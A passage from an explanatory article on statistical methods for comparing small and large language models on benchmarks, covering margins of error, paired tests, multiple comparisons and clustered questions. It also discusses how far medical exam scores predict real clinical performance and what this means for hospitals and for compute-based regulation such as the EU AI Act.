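| 100 | 0.5 | 3.3 | ±6.5 |

The first two error columns show standard errors, which measure the typical size of a random error. The margin is 1.96 times the combined standard error. The range within that margin of the score should contain the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind about 95% of the time.

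Going from 10 runs to 100 barely narrows the margin of error. If the developer calculated the error only from the differences between the 100 runs, the margin would be ±0.9 points. That is correct for a claim about those 78 questions, but far too small for a claim about competition mathematics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

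Turning off the randomness in a model's answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With the randomness off, it always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets the first question right and the second wrong. Miller shows that if the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, run error disappears but V triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. On 78 questions, the margin would again be ±11.1 points, and more runs could not reduce it.

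### The paired comparison

Question error usually affects a lead less than it affects a single score, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. The developer has to compare the models question by question to benefit from this.

In the kidney example, the trained model alone answered 26 questions correctly and the large model alone answered 16. Suppose the developer runs both models again. The totals happen to stay at 156 and 146, but some individual answers change:

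| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model right | 126 | 30 |
| Trained model wrong | 20 | 24 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 50 discordant questions, those that exactly one model answered correctly. If the models were equally good, each model would have a 50% chance of being the one that answered a given discordant question correctly, like a coin toss. Fifty tosses of a fair coin split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about 20% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.20. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The first run's split of 26 to 16 gives a p-value of 0.16, so the lead is not statistically significant in either run.

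The counts also give a margin of error for the lead. If b questions go to the trained model alone and c to the large model alone, out of n in total, the standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For 30, 20 and 200, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the 95% interval is 5 ± 6.9, or about −2 to 12 points. If the developer had only the two total scores and treated them as unrelated, the interval would be wider, about −3 to 13 points.

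The gain over the base model is much clearer. The trained model correctly answers 44 questions that the base model misses, and misses 12 that the base model answers correctly. The gain is 16 points, with an interval of about 9 to 23 and a p-value of about 0.00002. The exam therefore shows that the training raised the model's score, but not that the trained model is better than the large one.

A p-value of 0.20 doesn't show that the models are equally good either, since the interval allows for a lead of 12 points. A hospital that wants a cheaper model may only need the small one to be not much worse. If the hospital decided before the test that it could accept a deficit of up to 3 points, the result would meet that standard, because the lower end of the interval is about −2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets bounds in advance, to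 test whether two sets of results are close enough to count as equivalent.

### How many questions are enough

Before running a test, a developer can calculate its power, the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. For a power of 80% and the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (d − L²) / L²

L is the true lead and d is the share of discordant questions, both as fractions. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With a lead of 0.05 and the kidney exam's discordant share of 0.25, n is about 780.

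The kidney exam has 200 questions, so it would detect a true 5-point lead less than a third of the time. The true lead would have to be about 10 points for the exam to detect it 80% of the time. A small exam also exaggerates the leads it does detect. If exactly one of the two models is right on 50 of the questions, the most even split that reaches significance is 33 to 17, an 8-point lead. A developer whose model is really 5 points better would therefore either find no significant lead or report one of at least 8 points.

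Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example in which 969 are needed to detect a 3-point difference. But with the example's stated correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, the variance of the difference should be 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730. Including run error would raise both figures.

Few specialist exams are anywhere near that long. A developer could combine four kidney exams, provided all of them are fresh, or reduce run error by repeating the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that repetition can help a great deal in paired comparisons. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models compared question by question, run error was typically larger than question error. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by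 about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Averaging repeated runs would help the kidney developer more if the models' answers vary a lot from run to run. If run error made up 80% of the variance in the lead, averaging ten runs of each model would shrink the margin from 6.9 points to under 4, and an average lead of 5 points would be significant. If run error made up only 20%, the margin would still be over 6. The developer can measure run error by running each model several times, though the average lead may be smaller than the lead in the first run.

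Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only the total scores. On many tests, the standard error of a paired lead is close to the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For a score of 78% on 200 questions, this is 2.9 points, so a lead must be almost 6 points to be significant. The kidney model's 5-point lead is not significant by this rule either.

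### Questions that don't separate the models

The calculation of 780 questions assumes that the extra questions are discordant as often as the first 200. If the developer instead adds 200 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the split is still 30 to 20 and the p-value is still 0.20. The lead falls to 2.5 points and its interval narrows to about −1 to 6. The narrower interval looks more precise, but it gives no more reason to think that the trained model is better.

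This is a common problem, since all twelve main models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study answered nearly half of the medical questions correctly. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to check for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates high-scoring models. It also warns that tests can be too hard to be useful for comparisons.

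Developers can use other models' results to find questions of suitable difficulty before the test. They should not choose questions using the results of the two models being compared, because they could easily keep the ones that favour the small model. Dropping every question on which the two models agree doesn't change the p-value, but it inflates the lead.

### A one-question win on an AI governance exam

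*Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. On the exam for AI governance professionals, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 92.9% and the larger GPT-5 scored 91.9%.

The sample exam has 100 questions, but Witherspoon and colleagues removed one that asked examinees to put four items in order. That left 99 questions marked right or wrong, which is why a score can be 92.9% rather than a whole number. The paper's appendix confirms that GPT-5-mini answered 92 correctly and the other model answered 91, so GPT-5-mini led by one question.

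The paper doesn't report how many questions were discordant, but with a one-question lead the exact p-value is 1 whether the split was 1 to 0, 8 to 7 or anything in between. The result is therefore no evidence that GPT-5-mini is better at this exam.

Over all four exams, GPT-5 answered 337 of 369 questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 328. The larger model's lead is 2.4 percentage points, and Wang's shortcut gives a standard error of about 1.5, so this lead could also be due to chance. It is still better evidence than the one-question difference, which favored the smaller model.

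The appendix to Witherspoon and colleagues' paper contains a second case in which a cheaper model beat its developer's flagship, although they describe the AI governance result as the only one. On the exam for privacy technologists, Claude 3.5 Haiku has 75 correct answers out of 90 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 72. These totals are doubtful because each model's section scores add up to 61.

### Rank ranges in MathArena

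Some leaderboards show this uncertainty. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new mathematics contests and gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a score.

A paired permutation test can check whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance. A program swaps the two models' results on each question with a probability of 50%, then recalculates the lead. It repeats this many times. If the real lead is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the lead is statistically significant. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

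On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS 20B scored 89.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5%. Each model answered every problem four times, so the lead is only two answers out of 120. Among the 51 models tested, GPT-OSS 20B could rank anywhere from 2nd to 18th, and Gemini 2.5 Pro anywhere from 4th to 23rd.

The rank range narrows with more contests. Averaged over four contests with 130 problems in total, GPT-OSS 20B scored 80.4% and ranked between 11th and 16th, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and ranked between 11th and 17th. The small model's average lead comes mainly from one contest, CMIMC, where it scored 14 points higher and the two rank ranges did not overlap. It scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other two contests, by 7.5 and 5 points.

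Even the wide ranges may be too narrow, because the test treats the four answers to each problem as independent, although a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. The margins for the scores have the same flaw. Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-OSS 20B a margin of ±5.6 points on AIME, which would be correct for 120 unrelated questions. If the model always gave the same answer to a problem, there would be only 30 independent results and the margin would be ±11.1. The true margin is probably between the two.

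They defend small contests on the grounds that AIME, HMMT and CMIMC rank models similarly, with correlations above 0.8. They also sampled 100 solutions per problem from four models and found that averages of four runs varied little. The similar rankings are good evidence that a contest can separate strong models from weak ones, but they don't help much with two models a few points apart. The sampling result concerns only run error, because the problems were the same each time.

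### Reporting the best of many comparisons

The usual significance threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. A developer who tries the small model on several exams, or against several large models, has more than one chance of a lucky win. If two equally good models are compared on ten independent exams, and false alarms are equally likely to favor either model, the small model has about a 22% chance of at least one significant win. The developer can then announce only that win.

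Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models taking the same 400-question test. At least one of the six possible pairs appeared to differ significantly in 19% of the simulations. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and only three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly missed the threshold under a second, equally defensible method.

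The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences:

1. Put the p-values in order, from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, m.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. It and all larger ones are not significant.

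The same problem arises within a single exam when a developer looks for the topic with the biggest lead. Suppose the kidney exam has eight topics, including 30 questions on acute kidney injury. Of these, the trained model gets nine right that the large model misses, and the large model gets one right that the trained model misses. The developer could advertise a 27-point lead in acute kidney injury with a p-value of 0.02. With eight topics, though, Holm's first threshold is about 0.006, so the result isn't significant. On the other 170 questions, the split is almost even, at 21 to 19.

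A correction works only if it includes every comparison the developer made. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, therefore tests every pair of models and corrects for all of them, including pairs its user might not want to report. Readers can't see tests that the developer didn't report, so it helps if the developer publicly names the exam, the large model and the main comparison before running any tests.

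### Questions that share a case

Medical exams sometimes ask several questions about one patient. If a model misunderstands the case, it may get all of them wrong, so four questions about one patient provide less information than four about different patients. McNemar's test and the intervals above assume that the questions are independent.

Miller calculated the standard error on three tests with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjusted error was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

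Suppose the kidney exam has 50 cases with four questions each, and the difference between the two models' results is correlated at 0.2 across questions on the same case. The variance of the lead is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what it would be if all 200 questions were independent, as if the exam had only 125 independent questions. The interval for the lead over the large model widens to about −4 to 14 points. The interval for the gain over the base model is about 7 to 25 points, so that gain is still clear.

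A permutation test can swap the two models' results for a whole case at a time instead of for each question, so the developer doesn't have to guess the correlation. The same approach suits an exam with several rewordings of each question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* treats all rewordings of a question as one unit for this reason.

### The disagreement about small exams

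Most of the intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Specialists disagree about how many questions are enough. Wang accepts the approximation for tests with more than about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred.

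Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for models whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often each type of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. This interval is least reliable for scores near 0% or 100%, and it gives a model with a perfect score on a short test a margin of error of zero. For single scores, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects for this, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a neutral assumption about the model's accuracy and updates it with the results.

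The choice between the usual interval and the Wilson interval hardly matters for an exam the size of the kidney exam. For the trained model's 78%, the usual interval is 72.3% to 83.7% and the Wilson interval is 71.8% to 83.2%. The difference is larger for GPT-5-mini's 92 out of 99, with a usual interval of 87.9% to 98.0% and a Wilson interval of 86.1% to 96.5%. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to debate the exact cutoff in test size. That seems right for single scores. For a lead, the exact version of McNemar's test doesn't depend on the bell curve.

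Bayesian methods can also estimate how likely it is that the small model is really better. A simple version for the kidney exam uses only the 50 questions that only one of the two models got right, with a prior that favors neither model. It gives a 92% probability that the trained model is better on questions of this kind, and an interval of about −2 to 11 points for its lead.

NIST recommends a more elaborate approach, a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. NIST tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages gave. The mixed model requires more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

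None of these methods allows for errors from the test's setup, such as the choice of prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the kidney developer's standard errors were 50% too small, the interval for the lead over the large model would run from about −9 to 19 points. The interval for the gain over the base model would run from 2 to 30, so the training effect would still be larger than chance would explain.

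## What a win says about ability outside the exam

Suppose the kidney developer repeats the comparison on several more new exams and the 5-point lead holds. Chance is then unlikely to explain the lead, but the developer still has to decide how much to claim. The claim could range from the model's performance on a set of questions to everything the model can do.

| Conclusion | What it needs in addition |
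|---|---|
| The small model did better on these questions | Matching conditions and a correct answer key |
| It does better on exams of this kind | Questions that neither model could have trained on, and a lead larger than chance |
| It knows the specialty better | A lead that survives a change of format, and controls that separate knowledge from exam practice |
| It does the specialist's work better | Tests of the work itself, such as conversations with patients or decisions about real cases |
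| It is more capable overall | Tests in many other fields and of many other skills |

The small model lost its lead over the larger one without the answer options, so the extra exams support a claim about multiple-choice kidney exams but not about knowledge of kidney medicine.

Training on exam-style questions can raise exam scores more than training on medical text. Griot and colleagues contrast Meerkat's 18.6% gain from such questions with Meditron-7B's 4% gain from a much larger body of clinical text. The comparison is rough because the two started from different base models. Still, Meerkat's larger gain seems unlikely to come from learning more medicine, given how much less material it trained on.

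A model can also do a job better without knowing more. A small model that has practised interviewing patients might take a better medical history than a large one that knows more about kidneys. The developer can't infer the answer to one question in the table from the answer to another, so has to test each separately.

### Phi-4's other scores

Phi-4 is a good case for testing the broadest conclusion. It beat GPT-4o, one of its teachers, on mathematics contests that were new to both, and Abdin and colleagues also published the two models' scores on 13 benchmarks. These are seven of them:

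| Benchmark | What it tests | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's internal mix of tasks | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions exactly | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 39.4 |

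GPT-4o outscored Phi-4 on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, all except GPQA and MATH, though on one of the 11 its lead was only 0.2 points. It led by 16 points on PhiBench, which Microsoft had used to guide Phi-4's training. Anyone predicting the winners from the contest results alone would have been wrong on those 11 benchmarks.

Phi-4's training helps explain the pattern. In one experiment, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone and compared it with Phi-4's predecessor, which was also trained on web text. The experimental model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model evidently learned skills from synthetic data much better than it learned facts. Microsoft kept web text in Phi-4's training partly for this reason.

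Abdin and colleagues call the instruction-following score "a real weakness". They attribute it partly to training that focused on questions and reasoning, and they expect synthetic data aimed at the problem to fix it. They may well be right, but the fix would produce a different model. A hospital that needs discharge letters in a fixed layout would care more about this weakness than about the GPQA score.

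### Right, wrong and declined

Abdin and colleagues dispute the SimpleQA result. A typical SimpleQA question is how many more votes one candidate won than another in a British by-election of 1906. Before the final stages of training, Phi-4 almost never declined to answer such questions when it lacked the information, and made up plausible answers instead.

To change this, the team ran Phi-4 several times on each question in a trivia set. They then trained it on the correct answers to questions it usually got right, and on refusals written by GPT-4o for those it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o turn real questions into unanswerable ones, for example by replacing a famous name with an invented one, and trained Phi-4 to decline those. The final model attempted far fewer SimpleQA questions, and its score fell.

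The scoring formula explains why. SimpleQA's usual score, called F1, combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If c is the share of all questions it gets right and a is the share it attempts, then:

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

A model that attempts every question and gets 6% right scores 6%. Suppose training makes it answer 3% of the questions correctly and 3% incorrectly, and decline the other 94%. Its score falls to about 5.7%, although it now gives 3 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of 94. Abdin and colleagues are right that most users would prefer the model after this training.

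Their objection accounts for only a small part of the gap, though, because GPT-4o could recall many more of these facts. By the same formula, GPT-4o must have answered at least 25% of all the questions correctly to score 39.4, however many it declined. Phi-4 can't have answered more than 3% correctly. It may have declined some questions that it could have answered, but Abdin and colleagues themselves say that small models like Phi-4 could answer at most 5–10%.

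Most of the exams discussed so far give no credit for leaving a question blank. The mathematics contests were an exception: they gave 1.5 points for a blank, slightly more than the 1.2 that a blind guess among five options earns on average. On an exam without such a rule, a model loses nothing by guessing, so the score doesn't show how well it can identify questions it is likely to get wrong.

A lead in right answers can hide a more important difference in wrong answers. Suppose the evaluator lets both kidney models answer "I don't know". The small model never does, and gets 156 questions right and 44 wrong. The large model gets 146 right and 14 wrong, and declines the other 40.

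| Marks deducted for a wrong answer | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 146 |
| One third | 141 | 141 |
| One | 112 | 132 |

Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer makes blind guessing among four options worthless on average. Here it turns the small model's ten-question lead into a tie. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the large model wins easily. No single penalty suits every use, so it is better to publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers and let readers apply their own penalty.

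### What exam scores predict for doctors

Doctors who score higher on exams tend to have better results with patients, which gives licensing boards a reason to trust exams. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare. Compared with patients of doctors in the bottom quarter of certification exam scores, patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital in that time. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference in deaths is about 3 per 1,000 stays.

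Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training showed no link with any of these outcomes, even though the supervisors had watched the doctors work and the exam involved no patients.

Two later American studies found effects of similar size. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors who had taken its open-book assessment. Seven-day mortality was 8% lower among patients of the top-scoring quarter than among those of the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The doctors had treated these patients in the two years before the assessment, so this association doesn't show that scores predict later care. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) used data on 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's licensing score was associated with 6% lower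 odds of a patient dying in hospital (interval 1% to 11%).

All three studies include researchers employed by the organisations that run the exams, and none can prove that knowledge caused the better outcomes. Abulela and colleagues adjusted for factors including the patients' age and other illnesses. In their data, differences between hospitals accounted for about 12% of the variation in the likelihood of death and differences between doctors for only about 5%, so even a perfect exam could predict only a small part of what happens to patients.

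Studies in other countries also link exam scores to later performance, though not on every measure. Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues (2024) followed 56 anaesthetists in Ethiopia for *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality*. Each extra percentage point on the licensing exam was associated with 18% lower odds of a critical incident, such as a dangerous drop in blood pressure. This figure is very uncertain because the study was so small, and exam scores had no clear link with patients' satisfaction or with how many safety standards the anaesthetists met. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found that doctors who did badly in postgraduate exams were more likely to face professional sanctions later.

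Evidence for the wider programmes that keep certified doctors up to date is weaker. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 found better outcomes, 14 found no link and 3 found worse ones. However, these studies concern participation in a programme, not exam performance.

The findings about doctors can't be assumed to apply to models. Doctors who take a certification exam have all spent years examining patients under supervision, and the exam picks up differences in knowledge among people who already share those skills. Two language models have no such common background, since one may have had extensive practice at talking to patients and the other at choosing among four options. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) see "no compelling reason"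 to assume that these exams serve the same purpose for models as for people.

### What exam scores predict for models

Criterion validity is how well a test's scores agree with an outcome that the measured ability should produce. Alaa and colleagues propose a way to check it for medical benchmarks. A hospital would match exam vignettes with the records of similar real patients, then see whether models that do well on the vignettes also diagnose the real cases well. Alaa and colleagues tried the idea on clinical data and found significant gaps in the validity of popular benchmarks.

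Such checks are still uncommon. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models over five years tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 benchmarks, describes the step from exam success to clinical practice as poorly understood.

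Some evidence suggests that exam scores carry over to ability outside the exam. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) compared scores on MedQA with scores on 100 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and found a correlation of 0.946. But it compared only three models, and with so few, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 21% of the time. The *JAMA* cases also usually come as multiple-choice questions, so the result mostly shows that scores on one question set correlate with scores on another.

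Conversations give a different picture. HealthBench is a test in which a model replies to realistic health conversations, and a second model grades each reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The criteria cover such things as asking for missing details and telling someone to seek emergency care. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets scores on its harder version, HealthBench Hard, beside scores on the exam questions of MedXpertQA:

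| Model | MedXpertQA, text questions | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT (general-purpose) | 58.6 | 23.8 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Shanzhi-M1 (medical) | 19.3 | 44.7 |

The order on the exam questions is the reverse of the order on the conversations. The scores for the two medical models come from their own developers, so the test conditions may have differed, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for gaps of 20 points or more. KMed-31B scored within 0.26 points of Gemma on four multiple-choice sets but almost 28 points above it on HealthBench Hard. A hospital that saw only the exam results would have considered those two models equal.

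Some small medical models do very badly in conversation. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on HealthBench Hard, and all three had a total score of zero. They scored 45 to 47 for communication quality but only 6 to 9 for accuracy. *InfiMed-ORBIT* attributes this to their training, which consisted mainly of structured questions and answers. Such data doesn't teach a model to gather information over several turns or to explain when a patient should come back. The paper concludes that a model needs training in how to use medical knowledge, as well as the knowledge itself.

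A small model can also outscore a larger one outside multiple-choice exams. Vitabile and colleagues report that their 4-billion-parameter medical model, which had matched MedGemma 27B on multiple-choice sets, beat it on both the standard and hard versions of HealthBench, as did their 1.7-billion-parameter model. Three different grading models ranked the five tested models in the same order, which makes it less likely that one grader's biases decided the result. The developers ran this test themselves, and no physician graded the replies.

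Clinicians still did much better than specialised models in *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations that tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts. On five objective measures, trainees beat the strongest medical model, Baichuan-M2, by an average of 27 points, and experts beat it by 37. In ratings of style and judgement, the best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy and suitability of treatment, but the experts were better at interviewing, which an exam doesn't test if it supplies all the facts of a case.

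Outside medicine, ByteDance's research team built *Xpertbench* (2026) from 1,346 tasks that professionals adapted from their own work. Most tasks have 15 to 40 criteria, and a model grades the answers using human-graded examples. The best of 12 models from early 2026 scored 66%, though the top score has probably risen since. One setting of GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance but 42.8% in science and engineering. If a leading general-purpose model's scores vary that much between professions, a win on one profession's exam is weak evidence of ability in any other.

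### Trials with real users

In most of the tests above, a computer program or a fixed script plays the patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use anything they would normally use at home.

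| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose a course of action about as well as the other groups and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many people then left it out of their answer. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions when tested alone, yet it mentioned a relevant one slightly more often than the others when talking to people. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the models' ranking when tested alone still did not predict their ranking in use.

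Bean, Payne and colleagues then used 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to check whether an exam could have predicted these results. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. Simulated patients were not much better as a guide, because they did better than real people on average and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success.

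All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean, Payne and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit, which only a new trial can settle.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians made decisions about skin conditions with the help of a model, without being told that some of its answers were wrong. The model raised their accuracy overall, but it also led some of them to accept its mistakes.

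*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports a similar result from a study of 16 Kenyan clinics. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations, most often about medication. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result, but the average score did not show how often harm could have occurred.

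### A small model that matched a large one at a work-like task

A small model may still match a large one at practical work. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interview a patient before the patient sees a doctor. The model under test knows only the patient's main complaint and basic details such as age and weight. It asks five questions, each with a list of possible answers, and a second model playing the patient chooses among them. Seo and colleagues then count how many items from clinicians' diagnostic guidelines the interview covered, and give the transcript to another model to see whether it can identify the disease.

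Before special training, Qwen2.5 7B was among the weakest models. Its interviews led to the right diagnosis in 58.5% of cases, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 68.2% for human clinicians. Seo and colleagues then trained it on only 3,000 practice interviews, which language models had written and clinicians had reviewed. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion-parameter version matched or beat GPT-4.1.

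General medical training did not have this effect. MedGemma 4B scored below the clinicians on three of the four measures. Seo and colleagues suspect that training on standard medical tasks made the model worse at following instructions for an unfamiliar task, a weakness Phi-4 also has. They argue that once a model knows enough medicine, its success depends mostly on how well it uses that knowledge to ask questions.

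This is good evidence that a small model can catch up on a narrow, well-defined task. However, GPT-4.1 had no practice interviews and might have regained its lead with the same training. The patients were also simulated, always had the facts available and only had to pick from a list. Simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly in the British trial, so a clinic should try the model with real patients before relying on it.

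### What a hospital and a regulator need to know

A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines may be unable to run the large model. Whether the small model is good enough for the job then matters more than whether it beats the large one, and the hospital's main risk is that the exam overstates the small model's ability. Old exam questions in the training data, practice with the format and a lucky set of questions would all inflate its score.

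The hospital should therefore treat an exam win as a reason to run its own trial. It can test the model on the hospital's past cases, with the staff who would use it, and count harmful errors separately from the average score. The trial should include cases where the model is wrong, to see whether staff notice.

If small models can match large ones in a dangerous field, regulators could miss them under laws that sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Phi-4, this is 6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³, roughly a twelfth of the threshold.

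Specialised training adds little to a model's total training computation. Even if each of Seo and colleagues' 3,000 interviews had been 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them with a 7-billion-parameter model would have taken about 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-millionth of the EU threshold. The Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention the computation used to train the teacher model. A small model can thus benefit from a very large training run that doesn't appear in its total.

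Policy writers disagree about how much this matters. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that thresholds as then designed would probably fail to reduce risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but considered it the best first filter, because regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. They wanted regulators to use it to identify models that need closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

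The results for small models fit the second view better, at least for general-purpose systems. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o in mathematics and science but trailed it on most other benchmarks. Its wins show that a filter based on compute alone can miss a model that is strong in one field, but not that compute no longer matters. The EU's law partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and can consider benchmark results when doing so.

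On the original 200 questions, the interval for the kidney model's lead ran from about −2 to 12 points. A hospital deciding whether the small model could replace the large one should plan for the low end, where the small model trails by 2 points. If the same result came from an exam on handling dangerous pathogens, a regulator should plan for the high end, where the small model leads by 12.

A hospital and a regulator should also treat weaknesses differently. Phi-4's poor memory for facts is a good reason for a hospital not to use it as a reference work. It would reassure a regulator much less because, as Abdin and colleagues note, connecting the model to a search engine would help with that problem. A small model's defeat on an exam shouldn't reassure a regulator much either, because the developer may have used a poor prompt, and someone else could improve the model cheaply with a few thousand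 examples. Before deciding that a small model is harmless, the regulator needs to test it with search tools, with its best prompt and after some additional training.
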